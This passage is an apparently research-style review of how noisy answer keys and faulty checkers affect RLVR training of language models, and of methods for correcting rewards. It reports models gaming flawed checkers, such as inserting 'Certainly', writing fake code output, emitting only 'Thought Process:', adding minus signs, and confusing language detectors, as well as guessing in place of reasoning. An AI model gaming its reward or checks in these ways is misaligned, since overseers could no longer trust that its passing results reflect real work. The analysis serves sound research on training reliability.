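The training reward can be used to test whether the policy reproduces wrong answers. If 70% of the reference answers are wrong, a policy that never reproduces a wrong one can earn at most 30% of the available reward, or 10% if 90% are wrong. Any reward above that cap must come from rollouts that match wrong answers.

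By this test, Llama learned many of the planted mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that the training reward of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics followed nearly the same curve at every noise level. The model must therefore have earned about as much reward on corrupted problems as on clean ones, while its accuracy on new problems fell. In the other pairs of model and subject, including Qwen on mathematics, more noise meant a lower reward throughout training, as one would expect if the policy didn't learn all the planted answers.

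The Llama curves should not coincide at the first step. Because of the difficulty filter, the untrained model gives the right answer about half the time, and the planted wrong answer is only one of the mistakes that make up the other half. At 90% noise, the reward should therefore start well below its clean level. Either Llama closed that gap quickly, or Rahman and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they call the curves "nearly identical".

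The reward also doesn't show how Llama learned to match the planted answers. At 70% noise, there were about 1,430 planted answers, and Llama trained on each problem about 15 times. It may have learned which answer went with which problem, which is what Rahman and colleagues mean by memorization. But each planted answer was Llama's most common mistake on that problem, so a general shift towards careless first guesses would also have raised the reward on many problems at once. That shift would hurt performance on new problems more than memorization would.

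In Wilson and colleagues' measurements on this same model, a problem's own gradient contributed little, which makes pure memorization slightly harder to believe. Still, a small effect can add up if it recurs each time the model trains on the problem.

Yang and colleagues checked for copying more directly by sorting the majority answers on corrupted problems into right answers, planted mistakes and everything else. A policy that copied the key would get none of these problems right. At 50% noise with plausible wrong answers, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer became right on more than 60% of them before progress stalled, so the planted mistake could have been the majority answer on at most 40%.

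The true share is probably much smaller. When the reference answers were unreachable strings that the policy could not copy, majority accuracy on the corrupted problems levelled off at a little over 70%, so the policy would have got nearly 30% of them wrong anyway. The planted mistakes seem to have made the majority answer wrong on about one more problem in ten, although this estimate compares single runs.

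This set-up may understate how much a policy would copy wrong answers from a fixed answer key, because the wrong answer stored for a problem could change each time the problem came up in training.

Yang and colleagues also show the breakdown only at 50% noise. At 90%, we can't tell from the low test scores whether the policy was giving the planted answers or had just become worse at mathematics.

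### Becoming surer of mistakes it already made

Zhu and Kang argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reinforced its old mistakes without learning any new ones when they trained it on its own wrong answers. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct reference answers. Its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 9% lower, meaning that the model was more certain of what to write.

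Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards a flawed line of reasoning that the model already tends to produce. The model then explores fewer alternatives, and each round of training makes it more likely to repeat the mistake and be rewarded again.

The higher reward is weak evidence for such a loop, because the stored mistakes were already the model's most common answers. Suppose the model gives the stored mistake in 40% of its attempts and the right answer in 16%. Before any training, it would receive 2.5 times as much reward under the wrong answer key as under the right one, which is almost exactly the reported ratio. Showing that training entrenched the mistakes would require comparing how often the model gave them before and after.

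The entropy result is more informative, because both runs started from the same model and any difference must have arisen during training. Entropy also fell faster with the wrong answers. But 9% is a modest difference, and entropy covers every token of a solution, including its wording, so it can fall because the model sets out its work more uniformly, even if its final answers vary as much as before. Training with correct answers can also lower entropy, so a drop alone isn't a sign of error.

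Better evidence comes from giving the model several attempts at each test problem. With a single attempt, the model trained on wrong answers beat the untrained one on average, but with more attempts it did worse than the untrained one, by up to 6.1 percentage points. This fits the idea that training concentrated probability on the answers the model already preferred. The model would then give a preferred answer more reliably when it was right, but would be less likely to reach the right answer in repeated attempts when the preferred one was wrong.

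Zhu and Kang's format-reward run is a useful control because it also lacked correct reference answers but didn't favour any particular mistake. The model from that run did consistently better with repeated attempts than the one trained on wrong answers. The loss therefore can't come only from lacking correct reference answers, and rewarding the mistakes probably caused some of it.

The test problems were not the training problems, so the model had never earned a reward for its particular mistakes on them. What carried over must have been something more general, such as a tendency to settle on the first plausible approach. (The solutions also became shorter, which fits.)

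### Learning a rule from a faulty checker

The best evidence that a policy can learn a systematic error comes from arithmetic, where Egashira and colleagues introduced errors into the checker instead of the answer key. The problems were sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 problems, with four rollouts per problem. No problem appeared twice, so the policy couldn't memorize individual answers, and anything it learned from the errors had to apply across problems.

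In the near-miss and keyword runs, the checker rewarded every correct answer and some wrong ones. In one near-miss version it accepted any answer within 10% of the true value, and in another any answer off by less than 100%. In the keyword versions it accepted any solution that contained a certain word, such as "Certainly" or "python". For comparison, other runs had random errors at rates of 20% and 50%.

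After training, the researchers tested each model with a perfect checker on 500 new sums. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
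| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers off by less than 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors only delay learning. That fits the results for Qwen, which lost at most 3.4 points. It fits the results for OLMo less well, because rejecting half of its right answers lowered its score by 13.5 points. The gap remained after 500 steps, though more training might have closed it.

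Accepting near misses or the word "Certainly" as correct stopped progress early, but the models kept their ability to solve the sums. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model from the "Certainly" run solved 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

The "python" run collapsed, and Qwen reached only 4.0% even with 16 attempts. The two keywords had different effects because the reward was for the word, but training also reinforced the way of solving problems that came with it. In the "Certainly" run, the policy put the word at the start and then solved the problem as usual. With "python", it began to write code that it could not execute, followed by made-up output.

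A policy can learn a similar habit from a real checker. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the typical openings of a reasoned solution could fool the language model used as the checker. After training against this checker, the policy produced only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

To predict which habits take over, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a phrase t:

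$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of rollouts that contain the phrase, and A* is the advantage each rollout would get from a perfect checker. C(t) is positive if rollouts with the phrase are right more often than the others in their group, and negative if less often.

They then trained about 60 OLMo models, each with a different three-word phrase that guaranteed a reward. Two phrases had opposite effects despite having almost the same conditional advantage (C), −0.13 for "Reason step by" and −0.14 for "Let me verify". "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's solutions. With that phrase rewarded, the policy learned to repeat the prompt endlessly without answering, and its true accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9% of solutions. It disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%. When solutions with the phrase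 were better than average, accuracy usually stalled at a middling level.

The starting frequency matters because a correct solution without the phrase also earns a reward. If the policy rarely writes the phrase at first, it gets most of its reward from correct solutions and stops writing the phrase before it becomes common. This also explains why the "python" checker did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training.

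These patterns held across three random seeds, and the main ones also appeared with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the task was a single kind of arithmetic, and the researchers chose the rules themselves.

### What a rule in the answer key might do

No published experiment seems to have added errors that follow a consistent rule to the reference answers of a mathematics dataset and then trained on them with RLVR. Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes covers 16 studies of faulty checkers and references, none of which used such errors. The claims below are therefore inferences from the arithmetic results.

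A wrong reference answer resembles, in some ways, a phrase with a negative conditional advantage. A perfect checker would never score a rollout that reaches a wrong answer above its group's average. By analogy, mistakes that the policy makes often should spread and rare ones should die out.

The analogy probably understates the danger on the affected problems. A checker that accepts a keyword still rewards correct solutions without it, and these rewards can eliminate the habit of using the keyword if it is rare. When the reference answer is wrong, the correct solution earns no reward, so only training on other problems can discourage the rule that produces the wrong answer. How strongly it does so depends on whether following the rule would also lose rewards on those problems.

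Suppose a faulty script doubles a random share ρ of the reference answers. A policy that never doubles its results can earn a reward on a share 1 − ρ of the problems, while one that always doubles them can earn a reward on a share ρ. Unless the policy memorizes which reference answers were doubled, doubling earns more reward only if ρ is greater than one half.

Now suppose the script drops minus signs, and 10% of the right answers are negative. A policy that solves every problem correctly earns a reward on 90% of them, but it would earn a reward on all of them if it also dropped the minus signs. Dropping them increases the reward at any noise level, because the sign of the result shows when to do it and other answers are unaffected.

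To learn the rule, the policy would first have to drop a minus sign by accident. If that happens in 2% of rollouts, about 28% of groups of 16 would contain at least one such rollout. When only one rollout in a group matches the key, it gets a large advantage, and every problem with a negative answer would reinforce the same slip. The policy could then easily carry the slip over to new problems, even though only a tenth of the key is wrong.

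An additional experiment by Egashira and colleagues partly supports the distinction between these two cases. When the checker rewarded the word "python" only 50% of the time, at random, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, training slowed considerably but didn't collapse. A policy is much less likely to exploit an error that works only sometimes, provided that it can't predict when the error will work.

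Policies can also learn to meet reward conditions that have nothing to do with mathematics. In another experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so hardly any rollout earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. Accuracy then improved for both models because they could satisfy the faulty rule and still solve the problem, whereas a policy cannot match an answer key with a missing minus sign without giving the wrong answer.

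Errors that shared a direction or a wrong answer also did more harm in the arithmetic experiments described earlier. Majority-vote training provides an extreme example of a shared wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems this way, and by step 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. In one response it correctly worked out that a sucrose solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All the rollouts agreed, so all earned a reward.

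A fixed answer key couldn't start this process, because its answers don't change in response to the policy. But the example shows that a policy can learn to give the same wrong answer across a whole subject when every problem rewards that answer, even while it still writes out the correct derivation.

### Reference answers from a weaker model

A more realistic source of consistent errors is a weaker model that writes the answer key for a stronger one. Its mistakes may well follow rules, because a model that misunderstands a concept tends to get many problems wrong in the same way.

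*SwS* (2025) comes closest to testing this with reinforcement learning. Its method generates new practice problems in the areas where a model is weak. In one experiment, the student was a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already had some reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct supplied the reference answers. The student was generally better than this teacher but still improved after training on the teacher's answers.

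That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether the student would copy errors that follow a rule. Before training, the researchers used the student to filter the problems by difficulty. The student rarely gave the same wrong answers as the teacher, so most wrongly labelled problems would have looked impossible and been removed. The filter removes wrong answers that the student never reaches, which are mostly harmless anyway, but it can keep those that the student and teacher share. Two models from the same family probably share quite a few.

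Research on weak-to-strong generalization, which studies how strong models learn from weaker supervisors, gives more reason for concern. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested three series of models on two mathematics benchmarks and report that strong models can overfit a weak supervisor's wrong labels. They add that simply filtering out the wrong labels can leave poorer questions, which hurts performance on hard problems.

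Work on weak-to-strong generalization usually trains the strong model to imitate the weak model's answers. A policy in RLVR has to produce a mistake itself before it can be rewarded for it, so it should copy fewer of the supervisor's errors. This protection is weakest for simple mistakes that the policy already makes now and then, such as dropping a minus sign. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning from Burns and colleagues that a strong model could learn to imitate a weak model's errors when they are easy to learn.

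## Whether the policy learns to guess instead of reason

Wrong reference answers could also harm the policy without teaching it any particular mistake. If careful work often earns no reward, the policy may stop working carefully and give the first answer that looks likely. Such a guess can be hard to recognise because the solution may still contain several paragraphs of algebra.

### Recognising a guess

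An answer, even a right one, is a guess if the steps before it don't support it or if the policy would have given it just as often without them. The second condition needs more care, because a capable model can answer an easy problem without any steps, as most people can with 7 × 8. It works best for comparing two models on the same problems.

Four measurements can reveal guessing, but each can change for other reasons:

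| Measurement | Effect of guessing | Other causes of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Solution length | Falls | Less repetition, a change of method, the way the loss weights tokens |
| Pass@k | Falls if the guesses are always the same, rises if they vary | Ordinary training with correct answers |
| Faithfulness of the reasoning | Falls | Mistakes by the judge |
| Accuracy without reasoning | Comes close to accuracy with it | Easy problems, memorized answers |

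Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure how much of the reasoning a model needs. They cut a solution off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often the answer earns a reward. If the answer is already likely to earn a reward after a tenth of the solution, the rest of the reasoning contributed little to the reward.

A policy can give unsupported answers without writing less. Tests of the method used models deliberately trained to cheat. In one set-up, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. As the policy learned to copy it, early answers earned far more reward, but solution length changed much as it did in ordinary training. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer, and the policy learned to work through the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in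 front of the result.

Reading the solutions doesn't reliably reveal guesses either. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a checker that accepted any multiple of 5 as well as the correct answer. When GPT-4o read the solutions to identify those that exploited this loophole, its F1 score was 0.60 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A measure of how early the trained model committed to its answer scored 0.91. A judge that scores faithfulness by reading the text, like the one Rahman and colleagues used, may therefore miss some guesses.

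### Shorter solutions and fewer solvable problems

The main evidence that wrong reference answers lead to guessing comes from Zhu and Kang, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers as references. Its solutions were 5.2 to 23.9% shorter than those of the model trained on correct answers, and they got shorter as the noise level rose. The drop was largest on AIME, from an average of 1,343 tokens with correct answers to 932 with only wrong ones. Even 10% noise shortened the AIME solutions by 76 tokens.

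The model trained only on wrong answers did worse than the untrained one when both had several attempts at a problem. The gap was clearest on AIME and AMC, where the untrained model was ahead at nearly every number of attempts. On a single attempt, the model trained on wrong answers did no better than one trained with a format reward, and on some benchmarks it scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower.

Zhu and Kang conclude that noisy rewards discourage long chains of reasoning and push the model towards short, probably wrong solutions. This hypothesis is reasonable, but their evidence, length and pass@k, is indirect. They report neither how well the reasoning supported the answers nor how accurate the model was without it. The format-reward run also makes the hypothesis less convincing. Under a format reward, a one-line guess receives the same reward as a complete derivation, so the policy has no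 incentive to reason. Yet that model did better with repeated attempts than the one trained on wrong answers, so removing the incentive to reason can't be the whole explanation.

### Why solutions might get shorter without guessing

All these length comparisons are with the model trained on correct answers, so the gap could arise because that model's solutions grew longer, even if the other model's stayed the same length.

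Longer solutions don't necessarily reflect better reasoning. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, found that solutions kept getting longer even on simple questions the model already answered correctly. It attributes this to a loss that averages over tokens, so longer solutions get more weight. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but added little reward. Zhu and Kang's standard GRPO runs also averaged the loss over tokens, so some of the 1,343 tokens may be padding.

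But they used the same loss for the noisy runs, so the loss can explain the gap only if the noise weakened its effect. They tried Dr. GRPO, a variant intended to remove the length bias, and the solutions at 50% noise were still short. This isn't a good test, because both losses give every token in a batch the same weight and differ only in the scale of the whole update. Also, the comparison model, trained on correct answers, still used the original loss.

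Rewards can favour short solutions for reasons unrelated to guessing. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that correct responses were much shorter on average than incorrect ones, and warns that a model may learn from this to prefer short responses. GRPO compares solutions only with others to the same problem, so this would require correct solutions to be shorter than incorrect ones to the same problem, not just solutions to easy problems to be shorter than solutions to hard ones.

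*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers another explanation. In its analysis of PPO, positive rewards favour shorter responses and negative rewards favour longer ones, at least under some common settings. This would fit Zhu and Kang's result, since their model received more reward from wrong answers than from right ones. But the PPO result may not carry over to GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in each group add up to zero however many rollouts are rewarded.

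The choice of training problems can also reverse the trend. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct wrote longer responses when it trained on a mixture of image-based problems and DAPO-Math, but its response length collapsed when it trained on the image-based set alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO shrank responses almost to nothing as the policy learned to answer without reasoning. Neither experiment deliberately corrupted the reference answers.

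Finally, the model may have changed its method. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training on wrong labels made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code. If a short program replaces a long derivation, solutions can get shorter even though the model reasons as much as before.

### What pass@k can and can't reveal

Training can reduce pass@k even when every reference answer is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains this with a model of two competing approaches to a problem. If the right approach is rare, the policy may commit to the wrong one before it has sampled the right one often enough to learn from it. Pass@k should therefore fall mainly on problems that the untrained model could solve only occasionally.

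In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the model trained on correct answers outperformed every other model on pass@k, including the untrained one, by 4.6 to 16.6 points. The drop in performance on repeated attempts therefore came from the wrong answers, or from having no correct ones, and isn't an ordinary side effect of their training method.

It is less clear whether the loss indicates guessing, because guessing can also raise pass@k. A policy that guesses at random among 100 likely answers is right only 1% of the time, but it has a 47% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 64 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) criticizes pass@k for this on problems with short numeric answers. It proposes counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of attempts, a measure on which random guessers do badly.

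*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k grew, and sometimes overtook it. When a right answer counted only if a second model also judged its reasoning correct, the trained model generally kept its lead, though it showed no improvement on Minerva Math.

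A fall in pass@k is therefore evidence only against varied guessing. It is equally consistent with a policy that keeps repeating the same guess and one that keeps making the same reasoning error.

### When guessing pays

A simple example shows when a wrong answer key would make guessing worthwhile. Suppose that the policy can either reason or make a quick guess. On problems with correct reference answers, reasoning matches the reference 60% of the time and guessing 10%. On corrupted problems, the stored answer is the obvious wrong one, which guessing matches 50% of the time and reasoning only 10%. At a noise level of ρ, the average rewards are

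$$\text{reasoning: } 0.6(1-\rho) + 0.1\rho, \qquad \text{guessing: } 0.1(1-\rho) + 0.5\rho$$

| Noise level | Reward for reasoning | Reward for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The two rewards are equal when ρ = 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. In general, guessing earns more once the noise level exceeds

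$$\rho^* = \frac{R_c - G_c}{(R_c - G_c) + (G_w - R_w)}$$

where R and G are the chances that reasoning and guessing match the reference answer, and the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong reference answers.

GRPO turns this threshold into a range of noise levels because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If the policy nearly always reasons, few of its rollouts match a wrong reference answer, so the occasional guess that matches gets a large advantage. With large groups, guessing would start to spread at a noise level of about 43%. If the policy nearly always guesses, the occasional success by reasoning gets a large advantage, and reasoning would spread at any noise level below about 68%. Between those levels, the policy would settle on a mixture of reasoning and guessing.

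The result reverses if wrong reference answers are no easier to reach by guessing than by reasoning. G_w − R_w is then zero or negative, so guessing earns no more than reasoning at any noise level below 100%. With unreachable strings, for example, both methods earn nothing on corrupted problems, and reasoning earns six times as much as guessing on the rest. Random integers are similar, but when they replace every answer, as in one of Zhu and Kang's runs, neither method earns much, so training does not reward reasoning either.

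Plausible wrong answers aren't necessarily easy to guess. A common slip in algebra can lead to an answer that nobody would guess without doing the algebra. In the experiments with plausible wrong answers, those answers came from complete solutions by the model, so the model could reach them by its usual reasoning. If reasoning matches the wrong answer 40% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold in the example rises from 56% to 83%.

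On hard problems, the threshold can be much lower, because reasoning has a smaller advantage over guessing. If reasoning also finds the right answer only 16% of the time, the threshold falls to 38%. This may be closer to Zhu and Kang's data, since they used problems that the model had got wrong. But the model's solutions had already become shorter at 10% noise, far below this threshold. Reasoning would still earn more reward than guessing there, so at least the early shortening probably has another cause.

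### Guessing when the answer key is right

Guessing doesn't require wrong reference answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for the correct final answer and then looked for right answers with wrong reasoning. Four annotators sorted the faults into six kinds:

| Fault | Example | Cases |
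|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Checking three values of n and assuming that the rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
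| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Only the miracle steps are clearly guesses. Overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions involve some guesswork, but even counting those, fewer than half of the 131 cases involve guessing. Most of the others are faulty derivations that happened to reach the correct answer.

To find out how the model reached right answers through miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made it answer with no working and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33 to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems where the model's written solution had miracle steps and 63% of those where it had other faults. The model could therefore often reach the right answer without the steps it wrote, especially when they included miracle steps.

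Blind guessing can't explain this. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The right answer also appeared about as often on OlympiadBench, where many answers are formulas or sets of numbers. Mang and colleagues therefore think memorization from pretraining likely contributes, though they acknowledge the link is only a correlation.

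Educated guessing may matter more than the paper suggests. For an AIME problem whose answer is 468, the paper lists 13 of the model's candidate answers, and 12 of them are multiples of 13, as 468 is. Memory of a single answer wouldn't produce such a list. The model seems to have inferred something about the form of the answer without solving the problem, which would make its guesses more likely to earn reward.

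Reinforcement learning with correct reference answers doesn't seem to remove this behaviour. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check three models' solutions that reached the correct answer, and it found invalid steps in 20 to 40% of them. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO-Math, its accuracy rose steadily but the share of its correct solutions with such flaws stayed near 30%, so the number of flawed solutions that earned a reward must have grown. When Ding and colleagues treated these solutions as failures, the model learned more slowly at first but later did better on AIME 2024. Rewarding flawed solutions may therefore help a weak model early in training but limit it later.

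Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, tested, without relying on a judge, whether a solution's reasoning supported its answer. They used two reasoning models with 30 billion parameters and a checker that was nearly perfect on the problems. They kept the first 90% of each solution's reasoning and had the model complete it several times. For short, correct solutions to hard problems, only 74% of the new endings were right. Some of the original correct answers may therefore have been lucky, although the removed 10% could also have contained a difficult but genuine step.

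The original result and the results of the new endings differed more for short solutions than for long ones, which gives some support to treating Zhu and Kang's length measurements as a sign of weaker reasoning. The original result was also unreliable for incorrect solutions, a substantial share of which led to the right answer when the model finished them again.

Larger and newer models also take shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions to hard science and mathematics problems from eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Depending on the model, 8.2 to 44.1% of the correct answers came from guessing, searching through candidates or a similar shortcut. On easy problems, only 2.2% of all solutions used shortcuts. Shortcuts tended to be most common on problem sets with answers that are easy to search for, such as integers, and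 were least common on a set that asks for formulas.

The figures from Ren and colleagues are better read as rough estimates than as lower bounds. The researchers call them lower bounds because their automatic judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found, but the judges also wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered sound. A second experiment supports the main finding. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the researchers told models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, but the share of solutions that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%.

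These results mean that if a model often guesses after training on a noisy answer key, that alone doesn't show that the noise caused the guessing. The same model trained on correct answers may also guess, so it is the relevant comparison.

### Rewards for wrong reasoning in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions make guessing easy to study because the number of possible answers is known. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, calculate how often wrong reasoning earns a reward when the answer key is correct:

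$$P_{\text{spurious}} = P(\text{wrong reasoning}) \times \left[(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}\right]$$

Here n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, goes to s, the chance that the model prefers the right option despite its faulty reasoning, perhaps because the others look absurd. Suppose the reasoning is wrong 40% of the time, λ is 0.5, s is 0.4 and there are four options. The model then picks the right option in 32.5% of the cases where its reasoning is wrong, so 13% of all solutions are rewarded despite wrong reasoning. With ten options, that share of all solutions falls to 10%.

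Guo and colleagues checked the prediction with Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had DeepSeek-V3.1, and then people, judge the reasoning. Increasing the number of answer options from two to ten reduced the share of undeserved rewards from 24.1% to 9.5%. On medical questions, replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones reduced the share from 26.0% to 11.0%.

Easier guessing also harmed learning. Both models were trained on questions with two options and tested on questions with ten. When the wrong option in training was the one the model was most likely to choose, Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 53.2%. When it was the one the model was least likely to choose, they scored 39.9% and 49.4%. The models also wrote shorter solutions in the second case, although the reference answers were presumably just as correct. This is the clearest evidence that rewarding easy answers can shorten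 solutions, but most of the questions were not mathematical.

If the answer key marks a tempting wrong option as correct, that option encourages guessing instead of discouraging it, because faulty reasoning that leads to it earns the reward.

### Varying guessability and noise together

No published experiment seems to vary both the number of wrong reference answers and how easy they are to guess, while also measuring whether the policy still reasons. Yang and colleagues came close by comparing unreachable and plausible wrong answers at five noise levels. At 90% noise, the model fell below its starting accuracy only when the wrong answers were plausible. This could be because those answers were also easy to guess, as in the example above, or because training reinforced the model's ordinary mistakes, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

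Li and colleagues separated similar factors in the multiplication experiment described earlier by varying both how many problems shared a wrong answer and how many wrong answers the checker accepted. Sharing explained 43% of the variation in how far training shifted the model between wrong and right answers, while the checker's error rate explained only 12%. Two corrections to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

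This is good evidence that the kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. However, it can't show whether a model learns to guess instead of reason, because this model wrote only a two-digit answer, without any reasoning.

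## Ways to raise the tolerance and what they recover

Researchers have tried to repair the damage from wrong rewards by correcting the reward after the checker has given it, the stored answer during training, or the dataset before training starts. Correcting the reward is the mathematically neatest approach and seems to help against random errors, but it has so far recovered almost none of the loss caused by plausible wrong answers.

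### Correcting rewards when the error rates are known

Suppose that a checker rewards 10% of wrong solutions and refuses 20% of right ones, at random. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to compensate. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The denominator is Youden's J, here 0.7, so a reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. A right solution gets 1.29 four times in five and −0.14 otherwise, which averages exactly 1. A wrong solution averages 0. On average, the corrected rewards are those of a perfect checker.

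The backward correction requires both error rates, and its rewards vary more as J shrinks. When J is 0.2, the two possible rewards differ by 5.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by FNR − 1 if the reward was 0 and by FNR if it was 1. In the example, these weights are −0.8 and +0.2. A right solution then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training still makes right solutions more likely, because lowering the probability of wrong ones raises theirs. The average update has the same direction as the one from error-free rewards and is 0.7 times as large.

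Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random 10% of the rejected solutions to TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,024 rollouts and TinyV overturns 10 of the 62 rejections in the sample, the checker has rejected about 100 correct solutions in total. The false negative rate is then about 100/500, or 20%. One training run needed 8,255 calls to TinyV, which is small compared with the number of rollouts.

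With random flips at the rates in the example, Qwen and Llama models trained with either correction performed close to those trained with correct rewards. Both corrections also protected abilities outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when trained on uncorrected rewards, but stayed at about 74% with either correction.

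Cai and colleagues also simulated a checker whose errors depended on the format of the answer. It rejected 5% of correct solutions in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones, and rewarded 20% of wrong solutions. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% on six benchmarks after training, below the 20.3% it scored before training. It averaged 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models.

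### Why the corrections shouldn't help this much

If the error rates are the same on every problem, the average noisy update already has the right direction, and the backward correction can only change its length. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group, as GRPO does, would cancel the correction because the corrected reward is the original one shifted and scaled, so Cai and colleagues leave that division out. After the average reward of the other rollouts is subtracted, the correction only multiplies the result by 1/J, or 1.43 in the example. This constant factor has little effect with optimizers such as Adam, although it does weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

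The forward correction has a similar problem. Changing the estimated false negative rate adds the same constant to every weight, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant has no effect on the average update. That would explain why their results barely changed when they gave the method a wrong rate. They present this as robustness, but it also suggests that the estimate was doing little. (It can still matter in finite batches, where clipping and the drift penalty respond to the size of each weight.)

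Some of the gain could therefore come from leaving out the division by the standard deviation. In the test with random flips, every variant that leaves it out also corrects the reward, so the two effects are hard to separate. The uncorrected runs also look unusually weak. With the format-dependent errors, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 40.7% on MATH-500 without the correction and 68.1% with it. The same model reached 71.8% in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, with 60% of its reference answers altered. The set-ups differ in many ways, but the correction may be fixing some problem other than the wrong rewards.

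The experiment with the real checker supports the same conclusion. For three of the four models, replacing the rejections that TinyV overturned with its own verdicts gave a lower average score than using the checker alone. Either TinyV introduced errors of its own, or its rewards were more accurate but didn't help these models.

### Adjusting the standard deviation as well

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) uses the same backward formula but keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. It divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been with correct rewards, instead of the standard deviation of the noisy ones.

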